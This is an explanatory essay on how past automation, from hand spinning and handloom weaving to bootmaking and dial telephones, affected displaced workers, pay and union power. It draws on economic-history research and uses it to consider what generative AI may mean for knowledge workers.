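# Automation, displaced workers and the decline of union protection: past transitions compared, and what they suggest for knowledge workers facing AI

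## The workers, the unions and the transitions compared

Automation means giving machines work that people did before. Skilled trades have gone through it many times since the 1770s, when English mills began using machines to spin yarn, which women had until then spun at home. This section compares what happened to the workers, their pay and any union they had. Some workers were displaced, meaning they lost their jobs because the work itself was gone, not because of anything they did. Others learned to run the machines, stayed in the old trade for less money, or retired before their work was automated.

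The question now concerns knowledge workers such as programmers, writers, analysts and lawyers, who are paid mainly to handle information. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years and push unemployment to 10 or 20 per cent. The economics newsletter Platypus Economics discusses that warning alongside the history of Victorian bootmakers, one of the ten cases below.

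### What a union does

A union is an organisation of workers that deals with employers on their behalf. It does this mainly through collective bargaining, in which it negotiates one agreement on wages, hours and conditions for everybody in a workplace, firm or industry.

Many unions also control who does which work. Jurisdiction is a union's recognised right to have its members do a given kind of work, including running a new machine. In 1889 the American printers' union, the International Typographical Union, ruled that only "practical printers" should run typesetting machines in the offices it controlled, according to George Barnett's *Chapters on Machinery and Labor* (1926). Jurisdiction matters most when a machine is new and nobody has settled who should run it. From 1898, machines that combined pressing with blowing spread through American bottle factories. The Flint Glass Workers claimed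 them because pressing was their work, the Glass Bottle Blowers claimed them because the product was a bottle, and the dispute lasted until 1913.

A union can also stop production. Mass Moments' *Telephone Operators Strike*, a page from a Massachusetts history project, describes how New England's telephone operators did this in April 1919. The federal government still had wartime control of the telephone system, and the Postmaster General refused to discuss a new contract or let the companies do so. The operators walked out, and strikebreakers could not keep the exchanges running. Business across the region came to a standstill, and the Postmaster General gave way within a week. Once the New England company could negotiate, it took two days to agree to a wage increase and a guarantee of the right to organise.

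The operators had the bargaining power to win better terms because a strike would cost their employer more than conceding. Dial telephones connect local calls without an operator, so a walkout by the remaining operators does less damage. Automation can therefore weaken a union's bargaining power before any of its members loses a job.

A craft union represents people in one occupation, such as typesetters. Its strength comes from a skill that employers cannot easily find elsewhere, and it often limits the number of apprentices to keep that skill scarce. An industrial union represents everyone in an industry or plant and is strong because it can stop all work there. Craft unions dominated American labour until the 1930s, when John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers led a group of unions that set out to organise the less skilled workers whom most craft unions had ignored.

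A machine that sets type threatens every member of a typesetters' union at once, while a welding robot in a car plant replaces some members of a union that also represents assemblers, painters and forklift drivers. Telephone operators belonged to several kinds of organisation in turn. *A Century of Progress*, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers' own account, dates the operators' first permanent local union to Boston in 1912. Telephone workers later had "employee associations" run by the company, and then the Communications Workers of America, which Solidarities' *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators* describes as an industrial union for all telephone workers.

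Economists' measures of union strength include union density, the share of employees who are union members, and collective bargaining coverage, the share whose pay is set by a union agreement, whether or not they are members. The two can differ widely. In France about one employee in ten belongs to a union, but agreements that the government extends to whole industries cover more than nine in ten. In the United States a union usually bargains for one workplace or firm at a time, so density and coverage are similar and tend to fall together.

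The union wage premium is the extra pay that union workers get over similar non-union workers. If a union welder earns $33 an hour and a non-union welder with the same experience in the same city earns $30, the premium is 10 per cent. Finding similar workers to compare is hard, because a firm that pays more can also be choosier about whom it hires.

In economics, a worker's rent is the pay they earn above what they could get in their next best job. A union welder earning $33 an hour has a rent of $3 an hour while other firms still hire welders at $30. If robots take over welding everywhere, the next best job may be in a warehouse at $20, and the welder stands to lose $13 an hour. The pay a worker loses in a layoff therefore depends heavily on whether automation has reached one employer or the whole trade.

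### Ten transitions

The dates in the table cover the main period of each machine's adoption, which could begin long after its invention. The dates for the older trades are approximate.

| Transition | Main period | Skill replaced | Did a union exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning (Britain) | c. 1770–1830s | Spinning wool, flax or cotton into yarn on a wheel | No |
| Handloom weaving (Britain) | c. 1810s–1850s | Weaving cloth on a hand-worked loom | Local associations, mostly short-lived |
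| Bootmaking (England) | Late 1850s–1911 | Cutting, stitching and soling boots by hand | Yes: local societies, later a national union of riveters and finishers |
| Typesetting by linotype (US and Canada) | 1887–1903 | Setting type by hand | Yes: a craft union |
| Bottle-blowing (US) | 1898–1924 | Blowing and finishing glass bottles and jars | Yes: two rival craft unions |
| Telephone switching (US) | 1919–1978 | Connecting local calls at a switchboard | In some cities, from 1912 |
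| Computer typesetting (US and Britain) | 1960s–1980s | Operating linotypes and making up pages in metal | Yes: craft unions |
| Containerised docks (worldwide) | 1956–1980s | Loading and stowing mixed cargo piece by piece | Yes, strong ones in many ports |
| Factory robots (rich countries) | Since 1961, mostly since the 1980s | Welding, painting and handling parts | Often in car plants (industrial unions), less often elsewhere |
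| Generative AI (worldwide) | Since late 2022 | Drafting text, writing code, translating, illustrating | Rarely; screenwriters and some journalists are exceptions |

The economic historian Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, dates the destruction of hand spinning from about 1770, when water wheels began to drive spinning machines, and finds that its effects were still clear in the 1830s. Mechanized spinning also gave handloom weavers, the next trade in the table, their best years. Allen (2017), in *The Hand Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, explains that factories produced so much yarn from the 1780s that demand for weavers soared, before the power loom brought them poverty too.

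The evidence on bootmaking comes from Hillary Vipond's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), which follows individual workers through the English census. The sewing machine mechanised the trade after manufacturers adapted it to heavy boot leather in the late 1850s. In bottle-blowing, Barnett describes three machines in succession. The first was semi-automatic and still needed skilled operators. The Owens machine, introduced in 1905, needed only somebody to watch it, and from 1917 "feed and flow" devices fed glass to the older machines. Telephone switching took longest to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) shows that AT&T, the dominant American company, began installing dial equipment in 1919, had 60 per cent of its telephones on dial by 1940, and finished only in 1978.

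The trades differed greatly in size. Schneider estimates that spinning employed about 700,000 people in 1770, or 8 per cent of the British population. England had some 220,000 bootmakers in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty. Barnett puts the number of American bottle blowers in 1897 at no more than 6,000. The trades also differed in who did the work, which largely explains the last column of the table. Spinners were nearly all women and children, who worked at home and fitted spinning around farm labour. Hand compositors, the printers who set type, worked side by side in one room and had served an apprenticeship, which made them far easier to organise.

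### The case for the first Industrial Revolution as a precedent

Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, prefer the period from about 1750 to 1850 as a guide to AI over the more recent cases of robots and office computers. The economy around the recent cases most resembles today's, and Schneider and Vipond accept that closeness in time is an advantage, but they argue that for AI it may matter less than similarity in kind.

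Their first reason is that job losses in those years may have been larger than in any period since. Large shocks are rare, so a researcher who studies only the last half-century may have no comparable one to examine. In their thought experiment, an economist in 1750 has excellent data on the preceding decades and all the statistical tools of the 2020s, but still could not have predicted the century that followed.

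The second reason is what inventors designed their technology to do. The machines of 1750 to 1850 replaced muscle and dexterity. Textile machines, for example, did the work of spinners' hands and weavers' arms and legs. According to Schneider and Vipond, early digital technology mostly helped people do their work rather than replacing them. AI developers again aim at replacement, this time of pattern recognition and routine decisions.

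The old cases are also complete, so historians can follow a displaced generation to the end of its working life and then study its children. The effects of recent technology are still unfolding and are mixed up with those of global trade and offshoring (moving work to cheaper countries).

Completeness is the most secure of these grounds because it holds whatever AI turns out to do. The argument from scale depends on AI displacing people on a scale comparable to the first Industrial Revolution, so the comparison cannot be evidence that AI will do so. Much of the evidence for the scale of the earlier losses also comes from Schneider's own work on a single occupation. The contrast with the computer age is overstated, because computer typesetting and welding robots replaced skilled people outright. Those two cases are also useful for considering what unions can do, because they happened when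 workers had employment contracts, unemployment insurance and legal unions.

### How a handful of cases can mislead

The famous cases of displacement are a poor sample, partly because workers who left more records are more likely to be remembered. Jane Humphries and Schneider observe in *Stranded spinsters* that discussions of AI return to handloom weavers, bank tellers and telephone operators while passing over hand spinning, an earlier and bigger loss. According to Schneider, hand spinning was neglected because women's work left fewer documents, some scholars assumed that women had given up paid work by choice, and nobody had tried to count the unemployed from descriptive sources. The evidence on unions has the same bias, since Barnett's account of the printers and the bottle blowers rests largely on the journals and convention proceedings of unions that were strong enough to publish them.

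Restoring the spinners to the list distorts it in another way. Schneider calls their case atypical both for the share of the workforce involved and for the growth in productivity, which rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Feigenbaum and Gross likewise describe the abrupt removal of a major occupation as rare, and think that local telephone operators' jobs disappeared faster than most jobs at risk today will. A list of trades that machines did take over also cannot show how often machines fail to take over, or how long they may be delayed. Philip Arbogast patented his device for pressing and blowing glass in 1881, but for twelve years almost nobody used it to make ordinary bottles.

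Other things changed while the machines spread. Between 1899 and 1904 American output of bottles and jars grew by nearly half, and Barnett attributes most of the growth to causes unrelated to machinery, such as a preference for food packed in glass for hygiene. Few blowers had to leave the trade in those years, so the headcount alone would make the machine look harmless. The Depression slowed the conversion to dial telephones, and wartime limits on copper then almost stopped it. Containers displaced dockers, but they also made shipping cheap and exposed factory workers to imports, so they help to account for job losses in the factories where robots were arriving.

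The law changed too. Britain prohibited unions from 1799 to 1824, which is part of why the weavers' associations were weak. In the United States, Congress guaranteed most private-sector workers the right to organise in 1935, and in 1947 it allowed states to ban contracts that require every worker to pay the union. Comparing union membership before and after a machine arrived therefore captures the effects of these legal changes as well as the effect of the machine.

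Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T's engineers were recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, because the cost of connecting calls by hand was rising as the network grew. Mass Moments presents the dial telephone as a response to the strike of 1919, which fits the order of those two events, but the engineers' recommendation came before the strike. The strike may still have sped up the change in New England, since each regional company decided for itself when to convert.

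Feigenbaum and Gross could partly separate the effects of dial switching from those of the Depression because cities changed over one at a time. They compared places that had adopted dial with similar places that had not, and national events affected both. Most of the other transitions offer no such comparison group. There are no unemployment statistics for hand spinning, so Schneider relied on more than 200 descriptive sources, including the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey on poor relief. His evidence that work disappeared is strong, but it does not show exactly how many women were left without work.

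Differences in speed most limit what we can infer about AI from these cases. The linotype spread in about ten years and the dial telephone in almost sixty. Vipond concludes from the bootmakers that the pace of adoption determines which workers are hurt. She found that when adoption is slow, enough demand for the old skill survives to support people already in the trade, while newcomers have to look elsewhere. She told Platypus Economics that the bootmakers' transition was slow enough for older workers to get through it, and that a much faster one would make such a gentle adjustment far harder.

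## Jobs that disappear and people who are displaced

The number of jobs a machine eliminates can differ greatly from the number of people it puts out of work. Suppose a trade employs 1,000 people whose careers last forty years, so about 25 retire each year. If machines take over 25 jobs a year, employers can stop hiring and the trade will disappear in forty years without anyone being laid off. If machines take over 100 jobs in a single year, retirements cover only 25 of them, and 75 people have to leave.

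Incumbents are the people already in an occupation when the machine arrives, and entrants are those who would otherwise have joined it. In the slow version of the example, entrants bear the whole loss. They do not count as displaced workers because they never had the job, and many never know they missed one. The size of a trade at two dates cannot show which group bore the loss. To find out, historians have to follow individuals between those dates, or at least establish whether people in a given place could get work.

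### Hand spinning

Hand spinning disappeared, leaving large numbers of women without work. Schneider's estimate that spinning employed 8 per cent of the British population is cautious, since the historian Craig Muldrew's research suggested about 10 per cent for England. Nearly all spinners were women and children, and Schneider (2023), in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, estimates that spinning employed up to 20 per cent of those groups.

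Few of the women who spun had a single occupation or employer. A woman who lost her spinning work might still have work at harvest but earn nothing in winter. The damage therefore included both unemployment and underemployment. Nobody counted the people without jobs, and such a count would have understated the damage.

Schneider instead compared what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor still found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. Of the parishes that replied to the government's 1834 poor relief survey, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and another 14 per cent reported none. About 19 per cent reported seasonal work, including some of the 34 per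 cent.

The three surveys covered different places, so Schneider also looked at the parishes that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, more than 40 per cent of them had spinning, and only one reported little or irregular work. By 1834 none had spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. The new factories did not replace all the lost work. In 1851 they employed less than 1 per cent of the population in the jobs the machines had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5 per cent of the population would have needed other work.

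An older and much more cheerful view is that weaving soon absorbed the spinners. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who wrote well-known histories of English labour in the 1910s, held this view, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson have repeated it. This was certainly possible, because cheap factory yarn had created the boom in handloom weaving that Allen describes. *The Industrial Revolution*, an old economic history, gives local examples from the 1790s. Hand spinners at Kendal complained about the machines at first but later stopped complaining. In some other places, weaving paid so much better that women and children no longer needed to compete with the spinning jenny, an early hand-driven machine.

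The two accounts rest on different evidence. The Hammonds drew heavily on Home Office papers, which recorded riots and petitions more clearly than the situation of women who were quietly short of work. Acemoglu and Johnson take the episode from earlier historians. The reports in *The Industrial Revolution* come from particular places in the weavers' best years, and Eden's survey, from the same decade, also shows that work was still available. Schneider covers many more places and continues to a much later date. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, and the older view may be a fair description of some weaving districts in the 1790s.

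Weaving is much less likely to have absorbed the displaced spinners across Britain as a whole. The economic historian Joyce Burnette writes that one handloom weaver could need the yarn of as many as ten spinners. At that ratio, weaving would have had to grow elevenfold to employ every spinner. Burnette also finds that other cottage industries replaced spinning in only a few places. One was lacemaking, which paid women in late eighteenth-century Bedford about 50% more than farm work. A lace machine invented in 1809 destroyed that trade as well. Even *The Industrial Revolution* describes thousands of families in rural southern England in great poverty. It attributes this partly to the wool industry's move to Yorkshire, and adds that poor relief worked well enough to hide what was happening.

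Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s, and a 1780 booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced people. According to a complaint about woollen machines reprinted by Fordham University, twenty girls could now do the work of 2,000 women and children. Its writer opposed the machines, but this hundred-to-one ratio is close to the productivity growth Schneider reports for 1760 to 1830.

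Schneider's evidence has two limits. First, farming was depressed after the Napoleonic Wars and the population had nearly doubled since 1770, so women's work would probably have been scarcer in 1834 even without spinning machines. Several parishes named the loss of spinning without being prompted, which is good evidence that it mattered, but not of how much. Second, the parish replies show that work was missing for decades, but they don't separate the women who had lost it from those who grew up after it had gone. A woman who was 20 when Young made his tours would have been 84 by 1834. Wool and flax went over to machines later than cotton, so some of the women short of work in 1834 had once spun for a living, but many were the daughters and granddaughters of spinners.

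### Bootmaking

By contrast, Vipond found that 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared from English bootmaking between 1851 and 1911, but 144,000 new jobs appeared and few existing workers had to leave the trade. The number of bootmakers fell only slightly, from about 220,000 to about 213,000.

Researchers had missed this turnover because census officials decided in 1851 to sort people's descriptions of their work into about 800 industries. Officials had found the hundreds of thousands of different answers unmanageable, but the sorting put a woman who sewed boots by hand and a woman who ran a sewing machine in the same category, bootmakers. *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (Vipond, 2022) used software to recover about 15,000 occupations from the original wording. This distinguished the old trade's binders, who sewed the upper part of the boot by hand, from its cordwainers, who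 made the whole shoe, and from the new riveters and sewing machinists.

These finer counts at first suggested large job losses. In preliminary results from 2020, Vipond used the shrinking number of people in each task to estimate that the technology had left about 30,000 women unemployed and displaced 110,000 men. When she later followed individuals from one census to the next, she found that most people already in the trade had stayed in it. The numbers fell mainly because fewer young men entered.

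To follow individuals, researchers find the same person in two censuses taken ten years apart, usually by comparing details that should not change, such as name, year of birth and birthplace. Birthplace is especially useful in Britain because the census recorded it in detail. Many men called John Carter might have been born in Suffolk around 1830, but perhaps only one in a particular village. Researchers can then see whether a bootmaker in 1861 was still making boots in 1871.

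Some matches will be wrong. Only about one worker in thirty made boots, so a wrong match will usually link a bootmaker to someone in another trade and make him look displaced. These errors exaggerate displacement, which makes Vipond's finding that it was rare more convincing. She also reached the same result under several matching rules. Missing matches are more worrying, because a bootmaker who lost his work and emigrated would not be in the next English census.

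The finding is also less certain for women than for men, because many women changed their surname when they married. After the sewing machine arrived, nearly every county lost about 90 per cent of its binders. Most of the new machinists were also women, but they worked mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire, so a binder elsewhere who wanted to keep sewing boots would have had to move. If bootmaking did displace many people, they were probably women like these, who are the hardest to trace in the census.

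Vipond argues that slow adoption protected incumbents, and the opening example helps to show why. Platypus Economics reports that roughly two-thirds of the old artisan jobs disappeared. Spread over the fifty-odd years after the sewing machine arrived, that is a decline of about 2 per cent a year, slightly less than the 2.5 per cent of workers who retire each year in a trade with forty-year careers. Jobs disappeared faster than this average in some periods and some tasks, especially binding. Still, an old cordwainer could often keep his customers until he retired, as long as few young men entered the trade.

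It is harder to judge how much those young men lost. Vipond sometimes writes that they chose not to enter and sometimes that their opportunities vanished, and census data are not enough to tell which happened. The census does show that Leicestershire and Northamptonshire each gained more than 30,000 bootmakers and together had nearly half of the new kinds of job. A young man in Devon or Norfolk could move there or find another trade. Vipond concludes that when machines spread slowly, creating openings for the young matters more than retraining displaced workers.

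### Telephone operators

Feigenbaum and Gross studied existing workers and new entrants in the same trade separately, with a comparison group for each. Preparing a telephone exchange for dialling took two or three years, but engineers made the final switch in minutes by cutting the wires to the old switchboard and connecting the automatic equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross used AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date these conversions. They focused on 2,846 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because these cities usually changed over all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so.

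Larger cities tended to convert to dial telephone service earlier, and the comparisons allow for this. Some of the remaining variation in timing was nearly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. In the cities that converted, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent.

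Feigenbaum and Gross wanted to learn what happened to the women themselves, but women who married usually changed their surnames, which made them hard to find in later censuses. They used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. Descendants who knew about a marriage had often already linked a woman's records under both names. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,500 operators over ten years this way, roughly one in six of those they started with. They gave more weight to the kinds of women whom family trees tend to miss, then compared the operators with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

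Ten years on, operators whose city had converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone operators than those whose city had not, a reduction of about a third. The effect was strongest for women who had been over 25 at the start, who were also about 7 points less likely to be working at all. For younger women, the effect on employment was smaller and less certain. Operators still working were more likely to have changed occupation, and they were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than the ones they would otherwise have been in. That figure is based on median earnings by occupation in 1940, so it does not capture lower pay among women who stayed in the same kind of job.

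In a small survey from the time, the US Women's Bureau asked 78 displaced operators in two cities what they were doing a year later. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or on other companies' switchboards. The other 27, about a third, had not been rehired or found other work. Many of those who had found work had first spent time unemployed, and were earning less.

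These losses were real but smaller than a drop of 50 to 80 per cent in young operators would suggest, because turnover was high. AT&T's internal memos reported rates of up to 40 per cent a year. At that rate a company must hire 40 women a year to keep 100 operators, and perhaps 400 women pass through those 100 jobs in a decade. Most of the women at the switchboard in 1920 would have left by 1930 with or without the dial. The dial hurt those who had made a career of the work. Even their losses were not visible in the national headcount at first, because the telephone network was growing. The industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, after a decade of conversions, and the number fell only in the 1930s.

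With turnover that high, most of the missing jobs were ones that younger women would have taken. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off a first job for as many as 10 to 15 per cent of the women in the generations most affected. Yet they found no fall in the share of young women who were working, and no rise in marriage or school attendance. Young women took other jobs instead. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share employed as operators fell by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by about 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by about 0.8.

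Women in their early twenties often went into secretarial jobs that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers were more likely to wait on tables, and the occupations they ended up in paid about 2 per cent less on average. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but their wage data were thin and they could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. Their best estimate for employment is almost no change, but by the usual statistical standard they could not quite rule out a fall as large as the loss of operators' jobs.

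Feigenbaum and Gross ruled out some obvious explanations for the recovery. Dialling did not make telephone service cheaper, since companies often used the cost of the new equipment to justify higher charges, and it saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had never employed secretaries. They suggest that doctors and lawyers had wanted stenographers all along but could not compete with the telephone company to hire young women. In the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, conversion did reduce young women's employment, so the recovery depended on employers who could afford to hire.

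### Why the outcomes differed

The speed of a transition explains a good deal about how displaced workers fared, if it is measured for the individual worker. Dialling took longer to spread across the United States than the sewing machine took to transform English bootmaking. But an operator in Lawrence lost her switchboard in one evening, and no other company in town ran a telephone exchange. A bootmaker's trade declined gradually, and he kept his own customers as it did.

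Hand spinning also took decades to disappear, so speed alone cannot explain why it ended so badly. Part of the reason is probably the difference in productivity between hand and machine work. A worker with the new boot machinery produced a little more than four times as much as a hand worker, so some people could still pay for hand work. Spinning productivity rose more than a hundredfold, and hardly anybody would pay enough for hand-spun yarn to support a spinner. Slow adoption protects existing workers only while some customers still want the old product at a price those workers can live on.

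The location of the new work mattered most to the young. Factory spinning and bootmaking grew up in a few districts, while the jobs they replaced had been spread across the country. Established bootmakers could ignore this because they stayed in the old trade where they were, but it affected new entrants and any displaced spinner or binder with a husband and children in a southern village. The typing and restaurant jobs that replaced switchboard work were in the same city, often within a few streets of the old exchange.

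Age had opposite effects in the two trades where historians have followed individual workers. Older bootmakers were the safest workers in their industry, while older telephone operators suffered most from the switch to dial service. Older workers in both trades had the most invested in the old skill, but the bootmakers could still sell theirs, while the operators' only local employer no longer needed it. Economists studying AI also have to ask whether young knowledge workers can still sell their skills, because a company can hire fewer juniors without displacing anyone.

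Women's job losses were harder to recover from as well as harder to count. Spinning had been one of the few ways rural women could earn money out of season, and Schneider thinks its disappearance may have helped to push women out of paid work. Women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s. In American cities in the 1920s and 1930s, young women's chances also depended on which employers would hire them. Feigenbaum and Gross found that, after dial telephones were introduced, young women's employment recovered less well in cities dominated by manufacturing, where most of the jobs went to men.

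## Falling pay, in the trade and after leaving it

A new machine can lower workers' pay while they keep their jobs, as happened to the handloom weavers of the British cotton industry in the early nineteenth century. Workers may also lose their jobs and earn less in new ones, sometimes for decades. Only those who lose their jobs are displaced, so a count of displaced workers would have missed most of the weavers during the years when their pay collapsed.

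### The golden age and the power loom

As machine-spun yarn became cheap, merchants needed many more weavers, most of whom worked at home. Allen estimates that Britain had 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780 and 95,000 in 1792.

Pay rose along with the number of weavers. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage. Allen calculates that between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have at that ratio. The extra was a rent, which weavers could collect because their skill was suddenly scarce.

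Not all weavers shared in the golden age. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, quotes a witness who remembered weavers of muslin, a fine light cotton, delivering their work around 1793 in top boots and ruffled shirts. In August 1793 an Oldham diarist wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarse heavy cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life. Coarse weaving was easy to learn, so people who had failed at finer work took it up. The high rates for weaving also drew workers from other trades. Farmers had to raise wages to keep their labourers, according to *The Industrial Revolution*.

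Allen argues that this prosperity helped bring about the power loom, which then ended it. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on the idea without ever making a profitable one. William Horrocks of Stockport succeeded with a design he patented in 1802. His loom averaged only 35 picks (passes of the shuttle across the cloth) a minute over the working day, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. It could compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than handloom weavers. The dressing machine of 1803 also helped by coating the threads with flour paste before they reached the loom, so that one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

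Allen then uses a model factory with 100 looms to calculate how fast a power loom had to run to cover its costs. Between 1800 and 1817 a 29-yard piece of standard printing cloth sold for about 300 old pence (240 to the pound). At that price a loom with a dressing machine broke even at 33 picks a minute, just below the speed Horrocks reached. If weavers had still earned only 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the same piece would have sold for about 245 pence, and the loom would have needed about 70 picks a minute. Engineers did not reach that speed until around 1820. Allen doubts that anybody would have financed the many more years of development with no income from cloth.

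The estimate does not depend heavily on what weavers earned before the boom. When Allen first made the calculation, in 2016, he assumed that weavers and labourers had earned the same around 1770, and he still got a break-even speed of 64 picks. His other evidence comes from Ulster, where labour was cheaper. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but Irish weavers still made it by hand in the 1840s. Then the Famine killed or drove out much of the workforce, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers installed power looms. The Ulster case is good evidence that high wages encourage firms to buy a machine, but weaker evidence that they encourage invention, since the power loom already existed.

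Each time hand weavers accepted a lower rate, a power loom had to run faster to undercut them. Falling pay therefore probably slowed the spread of power looms and kept more people in a dying trade.

### The collapse in weavers' pay

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) relies on estimates of pay and employment that the statistician G. H. Wood compiled in 1910. The table compares Wood's figures for 1806 and 1820.

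| | Workers, 1806 | Weekly pay, 1806 | Workers, 1820 | Weekly pay, 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240 pence | 240,000 | 99 pence |
| Factory operatives | 90,000 | 121 pence | 126,000 | 124 pence |
| All cotton workers | 274,000 | about 201 pence | 366,000 | about 108 pence |

The averages in the bottom row are weighted by group size. In 1806, 184,000 weavers earned 240 pence a week and 90,000 factory operatives earned 121, a total of about 55 million pence. Dividing that by 274,000 workers gives 201 pence each. The same calculation for 1820 gives about 39.4 million pence among 366,000 workers, or 108 pence each.

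Almost all of this fall in average pay came from lower rates for weavers, rather than from badly paid workers replacing well-paid ones. Factory operatives were 33 per cent of cotton workers in 1806 and 34 per cent in 1820, and their pay rose slightly. If weavers had still earned 240 pence in 1820, the average would have stayed at about 200. The fall took place in an industry that had grown from about 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7 or 8 per cent by 1811–13.

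Acemoglu and Johnson find that weavers' real pay fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, while real factory pay fell by about 10 per cent. Weavers' hourly pay probably fell further than their weekly pay, because merchants paid them by the piece and they made up for lower rates by working longer. In the golden age they reputedly worked four days a week. By the 1830s they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

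A parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly earnings would buy if the family spent equal amounts on flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Chapman reproduces its figures, which fell from 281 pounds of food a week in 1797–1804 to 83 pounds in 1832–34. Weavers were petitioning for help at the time and had reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson point out that observers with no sympathy for them described the same poverty. The committee's figures do represent the worse end of the trade. Pay had fallen furthest where the work was easiest to learn. Commissioners who investigated in 1839 found that weavers whose cloth demanded both strength and skill still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst paid sometimes earned 5 or 6.

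### How much the power loom explains

According to *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, weavers' wages collapsed because the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820.

There were too few power looms to explain all of the fall in pay. Britain had 2,400 of them in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. Allen estimates that they wove 1 per cent of British cotton cloth in 1812 and 10 per cent in 1820. Yet by 1815 the average pay of all cotton workers had dropped from 200 pence to 150, more than half of its fall to 1820. Chapman estimates that handloom wages fell by 30 to 50 per cent in the fifteen years before 1815. When 10,000 weavers went on strike in 1813, the power loom was still at an early stage, and *The Industrial Revolution* concludes that machinery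 cannot have caused their distress.

Between 1806 and 1820 weavers' pay fell by 59 per cent while 56,000 more people became weavers. If machines had been taking the weavers' customers, their numbers should have fallen too. The increase also suggests that the trade was attracting people faster than demand for their cloth was growing. Weaving was cheap to enter and quick to learn, and *The Industrial Revolution* reports that weavers in the west of Scotland also faced severe competition from Irish immigrants. E. P. Thompson (1963), in *The Making of the English Working Class*, describes the same problem across the trades in which merchants gave out work to people at home, where so many unorganised workers were always competing for jobs that employers had no need to treat them well.

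War did some of the damage too. Thompson notes that the Orders in Council, the government's wartime restrictions on trade, had almost halted certain trades in 1811. But Chapman argues that the war cannot fully explain the weavers' depression, because the depression got worse after the war ended in 1815.

The power loom better explains the fall in pay from about that time. The number of power looms rose sixfold between 1813 and 1820, and hand-woven cloth had to match the cheapest producers' price, even if they made only a tenth of the total. By the early 1830s Britain had about 100,000 power looms, which wove more than half the cloth, and hand weavers' pay had fallen to 75 pence a week. Some economic historians put the main effect later still. Nick von Tunzelmann calculated that hand weaving could still compete in the mid-1830s for one common type of cloth. John Lyons disputed this, largely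 because von Tunzelmann had assumed that a factory weaver ran one loom rather than two.

Overcrowding and war therefore probably did most of the harm before 1815, and the power loom did more of it each year afterwards. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* observes that weavers in east Lancashire had known acute poverty only from time to time before the power loom. After the financial crisis of 1825–27 their way of life never fully recovered. Automation also contributed to the overcrowding, since machine spinning had drawn so many people into weaving.

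### Ricardo changes his mind

The weavers may have changed economic theory. In 1819 David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that his opinions had undergone "a considerable change".

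Acemoglu and Johnson think that the distress in the cotton districts changed Ricardo's views on machinery. He had read a similar argument by John Barton in 1817 and rejected it, so theory alone probably did not persuade him. In 1819 he entered Parliament and joined its committee on poor relief. That August the authorities used force to break up a demonstration for political reform in Manchester, and the violence became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Weavers' discontent had helped to draw a crowd of perhaps 60,000. The timing fits, but Acemoglu and Johnson accept that nobody has found the moment when Ricardo changed his mind. If power looms had done little harm by 1820, he may also have drawn a correct conclusion about machines from distress that mostly had other causes.

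Ricardo's argument in the chapter rests on a hypothetical employer, not on the weavers. The employer spends £13,000 a year on labour and makes a profit of £2,000. One year, the employer sets half the workers to building a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce £7,500 of goods as usual. After taking the normal £2,000 profit, the employer has £5,500 left to spend on labour. The employer is as rich as before and makes the same profit, but £7,500 that used to pay workers is now tied up in the machine.

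Ricardo also held that machinery could reduce a country's total output. The economist Nassau Senior replied, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), that cotton disproved this. Cloth production for British customers had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–20 to 400 million in 1824–28. Senior was right about cloth, but weavers' earnings were still falling during those years, so his figures do not support the optimistic view of pay.

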